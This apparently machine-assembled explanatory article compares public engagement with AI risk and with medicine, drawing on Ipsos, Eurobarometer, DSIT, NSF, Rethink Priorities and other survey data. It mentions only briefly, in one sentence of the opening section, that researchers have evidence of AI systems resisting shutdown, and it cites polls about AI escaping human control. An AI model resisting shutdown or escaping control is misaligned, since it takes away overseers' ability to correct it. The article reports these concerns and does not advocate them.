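# Public engagement with AI risk compared with other scientific topics

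## What counts as public engagement and how it is measured

Public engagement with a scientific topic means that non-experts hear about it, take an interest in it, learn about it, worry about it, talk about it or act on it. Government agencies and research bodies have surveyed public engagement since the 1970s, with questions on medicine, the environment, space and science in general. The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are a newer topic, and few surveys cover them in the same question as medical research. Comparing the two therefore depends on what each survey measured and how respondents understood its wording.

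### AI, AI risk and AI safety

AI risk means any serious harm that AI might cause, from job loss and misuse to loss of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable output, loss of control) and systemic risks (effects on jobs and on human autonomy). It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Even specialists vary in which harms they include, and two people who tell an interviewer that they worry about AI risk may have quite different harms in mind.

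Existential risk from AI is the part of AI risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". It describes assessing this risk as more a matter of prediction than of empirical science. Researchers have evidence about component capabilities, such as resistance to shutdown, but this is not evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

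AI safety is the research and practice of preventing serious harm from AI systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a similar definition, which includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They also show that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems, and treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed papers, found that the field covers much more than existential risk and placed it alongside safety work in other branches of engineering. This dispute matters for interpreting polls because some respondents may take "AI safety" to mean protection from deepfakes, while others think of extinction.

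Engagement with AI technology is distinct from engagement with its dangers or with research on preventing them. Using AI counts as engagement with the technology, and at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Some of these users never think about AI's dangers, and some people who fear the dangers have never heard that researchers work on preventing them. Medicine divides similarly into treatments, illness and medical research. AI risk corresponds most closely to illness, and AI safety to medical research.

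### Why medicine is the usual comparison

Medicine has long drawn more declared interest than any other scientific subject. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has surveyed public attitudes since 1979, and *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2002) reports that new medical discoveries ranked first for interest year after year. In 2001, about two-thirds of Americans were very interested in them, compared with 59% for local school issues, which ranked second. In a British survey in 2000, 46% were very interested in new medical discoveries, 35% in environmental issues and 22% in new scientific discoveries. American interest in medical discoveries had fallen to 56% by 2018, according to the National Science Board's *Public interest in selected issues* (2020), but medicine is still a high standard for judging engagement with AI risk.

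People can worry about illness without being interested in medical research. The National Science Board reports that in a 2002 survey by Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, only 6% of Americans could name the National Institutes of Health as the agency that funds most taxpayer-supported medical research. In the same survey, 67% could name the Food and Drug Administration as the agency that approves new drugs. Someone who dreads cancer and attends every screening appointment but never reads about clinical trials would score high on a question about health worries and low on one about medical research.

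### The stages of engagement

Engagement has several stages, and each needs its own question.

| Stage | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Awareness | How much have you heard about the risks of AI: a lot, a little or nothing? |
| Interest | Are you very, moderately or not at all interested in new medical discoveries? |
| Feeling informed | Are you very well, moderately well or poorly informed about new medical discoveries? |
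| Concern | How worried are you that AI could cause serious harm? |
| Salience | Which three events do you think are most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years? |
| Information-seeking | In the past month, have you looked for information about AI safety? |
| Action | Have animal tests of food additives led you to change what you eat or buy? |

The interest question follows the standard American wording, which appears in the National Science Foundation's *Public interest in selected science-related issues*. Interviewers first say that there are many issues in the news and that it is hard to keep up with all of them, which should make it easier for respondents to admit to no interest. Even so, only about 10% said they had no interest in new scientific discoveries in 2001. The National Science Foundation's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2004) shows that interviewers then go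 through the same list of issues, asking how well informed respondents feel about each.

Analysts often convert survey answers about interest into an index by scoring "very" as 100, "moderately" as 50 and the lowest answer as 0, then averaging the scores. In 2001, 47% of respondents were very interested in new scientific discoveries and about 45% were moderately interested, which gives an index of roughly 69. The index doesn't show how interest is distributed, so a score of 50 could mean that everyone is moderately interested, or that half the public is very interested and the other half is not interested.

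People do not go through these stages in a fixed order. In 2001, nearly half of Americans were very interested in new scientific discoveries, but fewer than 15% felt very well informed about them. People can also act before they understand. *Scientific Literacy* (Miller, 1983) analysed a 1979 NSF survey in which 74% of adults said that animal studies of food additives had changed what they ate or bought. Only 9% passed Miller's test of understanding scientific study, which required them to define the term reasonably and reject astrology as science.

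The gap between concern and salience is particularly important for AI. Someone may answer "very worried" when an interviewer names AI but never think about it otherwise, so a topic that worries most people can still rank low when they compare it with their other worries. Information-seeking is also hard to measure. In 2001 the NSF asked where people would go to learn more about an issue such as global warming or biotechnology, and 44% chose the internet, but people who gave that answer may never do the search.

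### Survey and media instruments

Closed-list questions, which offer a fixed set of answers, are quick to ask and easy to compare, but they prompt respondents to think about the topic. Science did not rank among the top 14 public priorities in a Pew Research Center poll of 2000. When a Research!America poll listed "more money for science research and engineering" as an item, 50% called it very important and 44% somewhat important, which placed it ahead of tax cuts.

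An open-ended question avoids prompting respondents, but it yields small numbers and requires decisions about how to code the answers. Otto, writing for the Existential Risk Observatory, describes four surveys that used the extinction question in the table. Respondents who listed AI, "robots" or "computers" were counted as aware of existential risk from AI, but "technology" was considered too vague to qualify. In the latest survey, 24% were counted as aware. The question comes closer to measuring salience than awareness, because someone who knows the arguments about AI well but considers nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid more likely would count as unaware. Otto calls the method rough, notes that some respondents did not take the questions seriously, and puts little weight on the 24% by itself. The sample was also only 300 people from the online recruitment service Prolific, so even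 with random sampling the figure would have a margin of error of about five points.

*Measure for Measure* tested different ways of asking people which political websites they use. Open-ended questions, which asked respondents to list the sites themselves, produced substantially less overreporting than the other formats, but a worrying amount of misreporting remained.

Repeated surveys reliably show changes in opinion only if the survey method stays the same. The share of Americans very interested in new medical discoveries fell from 65% in 2001 to 58% in 2008, but some of the fall may be due to the question moving between those dates from the NSF's own survey to the General Social Survey, run by the research organisation NORC. Ipsos' *Public Attitudes to Science* (2025), the main British series, advises similar caution about one-off changes after its own switch from face-to-face interviews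 to a mostly online survey.

Content analysis measures the supply of news on a topic by sorting news items into categories and counting them. According to Big Think, Pew used this method and found that science and the environment made up 3% of news coverage in the second quarter of 2007, and health and medicine roughly 4%. The count doesn't show whether anyone read the items, and it depends on the categories. *Science & Engineering Indicators* described it as unclear whether the Microsoft antitrust case of 2000 was a technology story or a business story. Coders face a similar choice when an article on an AI company's share price mentions danger in its last paragraph.

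Search and page-view counts record what people did, which can differ from what they say they want. Axios' *A nation of news consumption hypocrites* reports that only 5% of American adults said they wanted more sports coverage, but sport ranked third for demand in data from Parse.ly, a web analytics company. Konitzer et al. argue that passively collected data suffer less from poor recall and from people's wish to look good, though they accept that surveys keep some important advantages.

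One advantage of surveys is that researchers can ask people about their motives. A burst of searches for a cancer drug may come from patients, students or investors, and the search count alone can't distinguish them. Online traces may also be incomplete. Clemm von Hohenberg, in *Comparing self-reported and behaviorally tracked news exposure*, points out that they come from one device or browser, which may not represent everything a person reads. Vraga et al. (2020), in *Who Is Exposed to News*, found that self-reports and website analytics produced different pictures of the news audience.

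### Miller's attentive public

Jon D. Miller's model combines several stages of engagement into one measure. He adapted it from the political scientist Gabriel Almond, who described public participation in foreign policy as a pyramid. Decision-makers are at the top, followed by policy leaders outside government. The third level is the attentive public, people who are interested in a policy area and willing to become and remain knowledgeable about it. Leaders appeal to this group when they disagree among themselves or when decision-makers resist them. The rest of the public forms the base and mostly stays uninvolved, but it can veto a policy if it is unhappy enough. Miller gives the end of the Vietnam War as an example.

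In 1979, about 27 million people, or 18% of American adults, belonged to the attentive public for science policy. Miller did not regard the rest as ignorant, because no one can keep up with more than a few political issues, and about half of adults were attentive to at least one issue.

The NSF later applied the model by classing people as attentive to an issue if they expressed a high level of interest in it, felt very well informed about it, and regularly read a newspaper or a relevant magazine. The "interested public" has the interest but does not feel very well informed, and the "residual public" has neither. For science and technology in 2001, 10% of people were attentive, 48% were interested and 42% were residual. Even medical discoveries, which attract a lot of interest, had an attentive public of only 14%, so a similar share for AI risk would be ordinary.

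The newspaper condition now looks dated because it would exclude someone who follows AI closely through podcasts. Feeling informed is also a poor measure of knowledge, since about 70% of Miller's attentive public failed his test of scientific literacy. There is still reason to study this group separately. *Polling the Attentive Public* (Adler, 1984) argues that polls of the whole population can mislead on issues that most people know or care little about, and that attentive people's opinions are often better informed and more predictive of policy trends.

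A more basic objection is that people overstate their interest when asked. The National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators* gives grounds for this suspicion. Only 16% of Americans said they were following the mapping of the human genome very closely in 2000, compared with 61% for the rise in petrol prices. The 2004 edition reports that science and technology ranked seventh among types of news in 2000 and ninth in 2002. But it also reports that 30% of Americans said they had visited a science and technology museum within a year, so people may enjoy science without following science news.

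All of these figures are self-reports. In *The Immensely Inflated News Audience*, Prior (2009) checked self-reports of news viewing against data from Nielsen, a company that attaches meters to television sets. The self-reports came from a large American survey in 2000 that asked on how many days in the past week people had watched national television news. The survey implied a daily audience of 85 to 110 million for most of the year, while Nielsen estimated 30 to 35 million. Prior suggests that people cannot recall each occasion, so they infer from their interest in politics that they must watch the news often.

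Prior studied news viewing, so applying his findings to interest in science is an analogy. If people exaggerated their interest in AI and in medicine equally, surveys would still rank the two correctly. But in Prior's data, people aged 55 and over exaggerated their viewing about twofold, while those under 35 did so more than eightfold. If AI appealed more to the young and medicine to the old, the same error would make interest in AI look too high relative to medicine. The survey was more accurate about trends than levels, because it followed the Nielsen series quite closely once Prior allowed for the threefold exaggeration.

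### The rule for a fair comparison

A fair comparison uses the same people, the same question and the same date.

Differences in survey questions can make two groups appear to differ when they don't. In 2001 television was a main source of science news for 44% of Americans and 60% of Europeans, but the National Science Board warns against comparing these figures because Americans named one source, while Europeans ranked six and their figure combines first and second choices.

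An unrepresentative sample can distort comparisons between topics in less obvious ways. The NSF's 2001 survey had a response rate of 39% and too many highly educated respondents. More educated people are more interested in new scientific discoveries but apparently not in medical ones, so such a sample raises measured interest in scientific discoveries and leaves the medical figure roughly unchanged. Survey dates matter too. Otto's count rose from 15% in April 2024 to 24% in the latest survey, a large enough change to make a comparison between an old AI figure and a new medical one unreliable.

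Comparisons between topics should also match the stage and the object of engagement. How worried people are about AI is not comparable with how interested they are in medical discoveries, even if the same people answer both questions on the same day. A direct comparison needs both topics in one question. When the figures come from separate questions or surveys, the comparison is indirect, and only a wide gap between them deserves much weight.

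## How interested and informed people feel about AI and about medicine

The most direct comparison between AI and medicine comes from the United Kingdom, where the polling company Ipsos asked people how well informed they felt about each of 13 scientific topics. In the first half of 2025, 66% felt informed about vaccination and about half felt informed about AI. Surveys from the European Union, the UK government and the United States also cover awareness, interest and expectations, but none compares AI safety with medical research.

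### How Ipsos ran the UK survey

Ipsos' *Public Attitudes to Science 2025* (2025) reports the main results of the survey, commissioned by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency. Ipsos chose addresses at random from the Royal Mail's list of homes and invited up to two adults at each one to answer online. It sent paper questionnaires to some households that did not reply. Between 6 February and 4 July 2025, 5,281 people aged 16 or over took part, 4,647 of them online.

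The technical report, Ipsos' *Public Attitudes to Science Survey 2025* (2026), gives a response rate of 19.5%, the share of occupied addresses that returned at least one questionnaire. People who like science may have been more willing to reply. Ipsos tried to limit this by keeping the invitation letters neutral and offering a £10 voucher, and the opening screen presented the survey as one about the economy, jobs, government spending and new technologies. Ipsos also weighted the answers to match the population on age, gender, region and several other characteristics, but it had no population figure for interest in science to weight by.

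A significant minority of people left the online survey early, most often at the first set of questions, which asked for three words that came to mind about science, scientists or a related term. People with little to say about science seem most likely to have left there, so the survey may overstate how informed the public feels about every topic. The ranking of topics should be less affected, provided that the people who left were not unusually well informed about one of them.

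Respondents rated how well informed they felt about each topic on a four-level scale, from "very well informed" to "not at all informed", or could say they had never heard of it. Ipsos showed the topics in random order. They included AI, robotics, driverless vehicles, mobile phones, nuclear power, the space industry and genetically modified crops. Medical research was not listed as a separate topic, and the nearest items were vaccination, genome editing and the use of animals in medical research.

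### Feeling informed about AI and about vaccination

The 66% who felt informed about vaccination said they were either very or fairly well informed. Ipsos reports the AI results by gender, with 55% of women and 40% of men feeling not very or not at all informed. Since there are about as many men as women, roughly 48% of adults felt uninformed about AI, so at most about 52% felt informed. The true share is probably a little lower, because some people had never heard of AI or did not know how to answer.

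This is a high figure for a scientific topic. Only 43% felt informed about science and scientific research in general. Ipsos places AI with vaccination and mobile phones among the most salient topics on the list, while very few people felt informed about genome editing, nanotechnology, quantum technologies or synthetic biology. Genome editing has medical as well as agricultural uses, so people feel better informed about AI than about some parts of medicine. Much of vaccination's advantage may come from its being a routine procedure that most families have experienced.

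The gap between vaccination and AI is at least 14 percentage points, which is too large to be an accident of sampling. In a simple random sample of 5,281 people, a share near 50% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 5,281), or about 1.35 points. Ipsos gives a more cautious margin of about 2 points for questions that everyone answered. With that figure, the margin on the difference between two separate samples would be √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, which is about a fifth of the gap. Here the same people rated both topics, and those who feel informed about one probably tend to feel informed about the other, which would make the margin smaller. This calculation doesn't account for households that never replied.

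Men, graduates and people aged 16 to 24 felt better informed about most of the topics, including AI. On vaccination, however, women felt better informed than men, and people aged 65 or over felt better informed than the young. The gap in how informed people feel about vaccination and AI is therefore wider among women than men, and among older people than the young.

News coverage does not necessarily make people feel informed. The share who felt informed about vaccination fell from 77% in 2014 to 71% in 2019 and 66% in 2025, although COVID-19 vaccines were in the news for much of the time between the last two surveys. The move from face-to-face interviews to an online survey could account for some of the fall after 2019, but not the earlier one. Ipsos can't give a similar trend for AI because it changed the wording of the question.

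All of these figures are self-ratings. They can't be checked against respondents' knowledge, because in 2025 Ipsos dropped the science quiz that earlier editions of the survey had included.

### Whether benefits outweigh risks

Ipsos' *The application of science*, the online chapter on technology, reports that 80% thought the benefits of vaccination outweighed the risks and 6% thought the opposite. For AI, 33% thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 36% thought the opposite. The remaining 31% either thought AI's risks and benefits were about the same or did not know.

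AI's three-point balance towards risk, 36% to 33%, is best read as a tie. If all 5,281 people answered the question, the simple margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 points, or a little over 3 when adjusted in line with Ipsos' more cautious overall margin. The real margin is larger still, because Ipsos asked only people who felt at least slightly informed about the topic. This excluded those who answered "not at all informed", had never heard of the topic or did not know how informed they were.

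This filter probably makes public opinion look more favourable than it is. Men, graduates and people with many connections to science felt better informed and were more likely than average to stress benefits, so the people left out were probably more doubtful than those who answered. The effect should be stronger for AI than for vaccination if more people felt completely uninformed about AI, but even a sizeable correction to either figure would leave a large gap between the two topics.

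For several topics, feeling informed goes with approval. People felt relatively well informed about vaccination and mobile phones and were positive about both. They also felt relatively well informed about AI, but were divided on it. Ipsos concludes that public concern is not simply a fear of the unknown, and that making people feel more informed may not be enough to build trust.

The first conclusion is well supported. The second needs more caution because it rests on comparing topics, and comparing people suggests the opposite, since groups that felt better informed were generally more positive about the technologies. Neither pattern shows how learning more about AI would affect the views of someone who knew little about it, because education, age and daily use of AI could affect both how informed people feel and what they think of it.

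### What comes to mind without a list

People may feel informed about a topic they rarely think about. The opening question is a partial check on this because people answered in their own words before Ipsos had mentioned any topic. When asked what "science" brought to mind, 21% gave words related to medicine, health and preventing disease. For "research and innovation", 25% gave words about technology and tools, including 6% who mentioned AI.

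These two figures are not directly comparable, because the prompts differed and one covers a whole field while the other covers a single technology. But they suggest that many people think of medicine as part of science. Women were more likely than men to associate science with medicine, while men were more likely to associate research and innovation with technology and AI. People aged 65 or over more often associated research and innovation with medicine, and people aged 16 to 24 more often associated them with technology and AI.

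Even so, people can think of medicine as a science without feeling informed about what medical research does. Ipsos asked how informed people felt about the contribution of science, research and innovation to five areas of public life. They felt best informed about clean energy and improving the National Health Service (NHS), but in every area only a minority felt informed. Many of the 66% who felt informed about vaccination must therefore not have felt informed about how research improves the NHS.

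### Medical discoveries in the European survey

The low score for research on the NHS is similar to a result from the rest of Europe. The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) presents Special Eurobarometer 557, for which the research company Verian interviewed 34,207 people in the 27 EU countries and eight others between 12 September and 10 October 2024. Verian asked people how well informed they felt about six subjects, and they felt least informed about new medical discoveries.

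In the EU, 79% of people felt very or moderately well informed about environmental problems, 75% about politics, 65% about sport and 63% about culture and the arts. Fewer felt this well informed about new scientific discoveries and technological developments (56%) or new medical discoveries (52%). Only 10% felt very well informed about medical discoveries, compared with 26% for sports news.

The two surveys were a few months apart, but vaccination scored highly in one and medical discoveries scored poorly in the other. The difference in wording is a likely reason. Someone can feel informed about vaccination after talking to a nurse, but feeling informed about new discoveries requires keeping up with the news. Medicine's lead over AI in the UK may therefore reflect familiarity with vaccination rather than with medical research. The UK figure for AI, about half, is no worse than the 52% for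 medical discoveries. But the surveys differ in country, date and answer scale, so this comparison can't establish whether people feel better informed about AI or about medical discoveries.

The low rank of medical discoveries does not necessarily mean that people lack interest in them, since they long ranked first for interest in American surveys. People may set a higher standard for feeling informed about medicine than about sport, or they may want medical news but find it hard to follow. The Commission's results offer some support for the second explanation, as 58% of EU citizens wanted to learn more about scientific developments and 53% agreed that science was so complicated that they did not understand much of it.

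By autumn 2024, the share of people in the EU who felt informed about medical discoveries had fallen by 15 points since 2021, when COVID-19 dominated the news. The end of the emergency may explain the drop, but the European Commission advises caution in comparing the surveys because the pandemic forced some countries to conduct the 2021 survey online. The EU average also hides large differences between countries. In Portugal, 77% of people felt poorly informed, compared with 30% in Denmark.

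In the same survey, 37% of EU citizens said they felt well informed about the potential benefits of using AI in scientific work, and 35% about its potential risks. The 35% figure is these surveys' closest measure of how informed people feel about AI risk, and it is 17 points below the figure for medical discoveries among the same people. But the question covered only scientists' use of AI, which most people never see. A question about AI-generated scams or job losses might have produced a much higher figure.

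### Hopes for AI and for medical research

Verian also asked whether new technologies in nine areas would have a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on people's way of life in the next 20 years. AI ranked last in this direct comparison.

| Area | Share of EU citizens expecting a positive effect, autumn 2024 | Change since 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 87% | new item |
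| Information and communication technology | 79% | −3 |
| Vaccines and combatting infectious diseases | 77% | −9 |
| Nanotechnology | 76% | +3 |
| Brain and cognitive enhancement | 73% | +2 |
| Biotechnology and genetic engineering | 67% | −3 |
| Space exploration | 65% | −4 |
| Nuclear energy | 56% | +10 |
| Artificial intelligence | 55% | −6 |

Optimism about vaccines fell by more than optimism about AI, but vaccines still led by 22 points. The gap varied by country. It was larger in the UK, which Verian also surveyed, where 86% expected a positive effect from vaccines and 55% from AI. In Malta the shares were equal, at 69%. In Türkiye more people were positive about AI (81%) than about vaccines (67%).

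Attitudes to nanotechnology suggest that unfamiliarity alone does not explain doubts about AI. Few people in the UK felt informed about nanotechnology in the Ipsos survey, yet 75% of respondents in the European survey expected it to have a positive effect. People seem willing to think well of a technology they know little about, but they are less willing to do so with AI.

The UK results for AI also seem to depend heavily on the wording of the question. In autumn 2024, 55% expected AI to have a positive effect, but in 2025 only 33% of those Ipsos asked thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Opinion may have worsened between the surveys, but a simpler explanation is that Ipsos asked people to weigh the risks against the benefits and let them answer that the two were about the same. Vaccination was well ahead of AI under both wordings, so its lead is more reliable than either figure for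 AI.

Health and medical care also ranked highest when EU citizens were asked to choose, from a list, up to three areas that research and innovation would affect most in the coming years. It was chosen by 47%, followed by the fight against climate change with 34% and energy supply with 32%. Times Higher Education's *Distrust in institutions doesn't extend to science or universities* describes UK polling in which most groups of voters would prioritise biology and medical technologies over other fields.

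Some of people's goodwill towards medicine extends to AI used in medicine. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2026) includes an August 2024 survey in which 44% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, and 19% a negative one. Far fewer expected a positive effect on education (24%) or on how people do their jobs (23%). People who answer favourably about AI may therefore do so partly because they hope for better medical treatment.

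### Awareness and interest in the newest surveys

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97% were at least aware of AI (DSIT, 2026). In the United States, Pew Research Center found that almost all adults had heard or read at least a little about AI by June 2025.

Nearly everyone now says they have heard of AI, so the question no longer separates people who follow it from people who only know the name. The share of Americans who have heard "a lot" about AI is more informative. It rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in June 2025, when about half had still heard only a little or nothing. These figures are about AI in general, not its dangers.

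In the UK, most people express some concern about AI when a questionnaire prompts them. When DSIT asked about the risks of using AI, 74% chose inaccurate information, 69% privacy and security, and 63% job losses. Only 3% had no concerns. The six most common answers also included misinformation, misleading images or videos, and damage to people's ability to think for themselves. None of the six concerned extinction or loss of human control, so the high concern in this survey is not evidence of concern about existential risk.

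Interest is harder to compare than awareness, because neither Ipsos nor DSIT reports a question on interest in AI or in medicine specifically. Both asked about people's relationship with science as a whole. In the Ipsos survey, 21% felt connected with science and actively sought it out, 63% were interested but made no special effort to keep informed, and 16% felt that science was not for them. Mathieson's article for the Royal Institution, *What do the UK public really think about science?*, treats the belief that most people are uninterested in science as a myth. The Ipsos figures support her view, but many people who say they are interested in a topic may learn about it only when it reaches them through the news or a conversation.

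DSIT asked almost the same question within a year and got a different result: 28% connected, 49% interested but making no special effort, and 23% who felt that science was not for them. Both organisations sampled addresses at random and collected most answers online, and both samples are too large for chance to explain a 14-point difference in the middle group. Public opinion may have become more polarised, but the rest of each survey may also have affected the answers. Ipsos asked the question near the start of a long questionnaire about science, after some people had dropped out. DSIT's survey also covered internet use, digital skills and government services.

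Two careful surveys in the same country can differ by 14 points on nearly the same question, so a gap of that size between one survey's figure for AI and another's figure for medicine is weak evidence of a real difference between the two topics.

This limit matters most for the United States. The National Science Board's 56% for interest in medical discoveries dates from 2018, before COVID-19 and the spread of AI chatbots. Pew's 47% for AI dates from 2025 and measures how much people had heard about it, so the two figures can't show whether Americans are now more interested in medicine than in AI.

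### Figures that can stand in for AI safety

None of these surveys reports how interested or informed people feel about AI safety as a field of research. The Ipsos questionnaire comes close only where it asks whether people would like to join an ethics, governance or advisory committee and gives AI research as one example of a subject. The available figures can still set some bounds on interest and how informed people feel, if each is used as a proxy for the right thing.

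People who have never heard of AI can't have heard of research to make it safe, so at most 97% of the UK public can be aware of AI safety, and the true share could be far lower. People who feel uninformed about AI are also unlikely to feel informed about research into its dangers, so the UK figures suggest that less than about half the public feels informed about AI safety.

The European figure of 35% for the risks of AI in scientific work is closer in subject, but it covers the risks rather than the research on them. It could also be too low for AI risk in general, because most people do not see how scientists use AI.

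In DSIT's survey, 80% agreed that government legislation was needed to make AI systems safer, including 59% who strongly agreed. This is evidence that people want what AI safety research aims to achieve, but it doesn't show that they know the research exists.

The European Commission could get a better measure by adding one subject, research on making AI safe, to the list in its existing survey, which already includes new medical discoveries.

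## Where AI risk ranks among other worries

Most Americans say they are worried about AI when a pollster raises the subject, but very few mention it when they have to name the country's biggest problem themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in July to name the most important problem facing the country, fewer than one in 200 gave an answer about advances in technology. The polls are more than two months apart, and people in the AI industry issued some alarming warnings in between, but most of the gap probably comes from the form of the question, because people can worry about many things at once and seldom put AI first.

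### Concern when the question names AI

In a Quinnipiac University poll of US adults, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

Someone who answers "somewhat concerned" might expect a disaster, or might think one very unlikely but too serious to ignore. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies public attitudes to global risks, made this criticism in 2023 of a similar question from the polling company YouGov. YouGov had asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Respondents could have been reporting how likely they thought this was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it.

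In April 2023 Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults. Only 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9% within ten years. Asked separately how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72% answered a little or not at all. Both the 22% and the share who worried more than a little were much lower than YouGov's 46%. Rethink Priorities did not ask how much people worried about other subjects, such as illness, so its results can't show whether AI worried them less.

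The 73% in 2026 also reflects more than the fear of AI escaping human control. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. Many of those concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of war or terrorism.

Other polls from the same period asked different questions and found similar levels of concern. In September 2026, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults how likely a catastrophe was. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were almost certain of it. Another 22% saw very little or no risk. "Terrified" is too strong for this result, because someone can think an event moderately likely without feeling much fear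 of it.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They want to slow AI development but not stop it.

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Respondents did not have to choose between these aims, so the poll does not show which one they would put first. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the article mentioned the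 film *Terminator* but said his main concern was job losses, including his own.

### Choosing between threats to humanity

AI ranks much lower when people have to choose between threats. In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. A pandemic got 8%, and AI came last of the five threats named, with 4%, behind an asteroid impact.

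More than a fifth of respondents thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, but only one in 25 thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. The same people answered both questions, so neither the date nor the sample can explain the difference. Most of those who took the risk from AI seriously thought something else was more likely.

British surveys show how much a list of options can affect the result. In 2023 YouGov asked people to pick up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. Elsey and Moss (2024) report in *British public perception of existential risks* that 55% picked nuclear war, 38% climate change, 29% a pandemic, 20% a meteor or asteroid and 17% AI, the same share as picked the extinction of bees.

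Elsey and Moss, who work at Rethink Priorities, then asked a similar question without a list. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, 1,452 British adults wrote down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The researchers used an AI model to sort the answers into categories, checked the sorting by hand, and weighted the results to match the adult population. They estimated that 58% of adults would mention climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, 10% natural disasters and 9% AI.

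The share of respondents who named AI was therefore about half as large without a list, even though people gave more answers. About 90% of respondents in the open-ended survey named three threats, whereas YouGov's respondents picked roughly two on average. AI made up 8% or 9% of all answers in the YouGov poll (17 ÷ 2) and about 3% in the open-ended survey (9 ÷ 3). Climate change and pandemics did better without a list, so having to think of their own answers does not fully explain why fewer people named AI.

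Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. The survey can't show which is right. If the first is, AI comes to mind less readily than the list question suggests, and if the second is, the open-ended question understates how many people have thought about it.

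AI's rank also depends on which other threats are listed, because a respondent who picks one threat has fewer choices left for the rest. RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. AI could rank fourth among these six but much lower on a list that also included conventional war, famine and pollution, even if nobody's opinion of AI changed.

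Party differences are a real example of this effect. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But in 2023 Rethink Priorities found Republicans more likely than Democrats to choose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, by 6% to 3%. Some of the difference between the surveys may be a real change in opinion over three years, but Democrats were also far more likely to choose climate change, which left fewer of them to choose anything else.

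Elsey and Moss noticed a similar pattern in Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to mention AI. They suggest that these voters were freer to give a less obvious answer because fewer of them mentioned climate change, but they advise caution about the result.

### Why some people put other risks first

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed with a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and why. The statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In the new sample, 31% disagreed, and Rethink Priorities sorted their explanations by theme.

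The most common explanation, which 36% of these people gave, was that other priorities mattered more. Twenty-three percent did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought that AI was not yet a threat. About 9% expected AI to remain under human control, and 3% dismissed the danger as science fiction. Some people gave more than one reason.

The 36% is a share of those who disagreed, so about 11% of the whole sample (0.36 × 31.2%), rather than a third of the public, gave more urgent worries as a reason for disagreeing. The statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, and many people responded to that comparison. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities points out that people who object to the comparison may still want action on AI.

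Many respondents brought up a priority that the statement had not mentioned, most often climate change. They tended to argue that climate change was already happening, while dangerous AI was years away. Among those who disagreed with the statement, 43% of younger people said other priorities mattered more, compared with 28% of older people.

The survey also shows that people's agreement that a risk should be a priority is a weak guide to how they rank it against other risks. In 2023 most Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. These views are consistent, since governments can work on several dangers at once.

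### AI and illness in the survey of American fears

AI seems to rank far higher in the 2026 edition of Chapman University's annual survey of fears. According to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*, 51.9% of more than 1,200 respondents were afraid of AI harming the political process, and 51.8% were afraid of a loved one becoming seriously ill. AI's effect on politics ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war.

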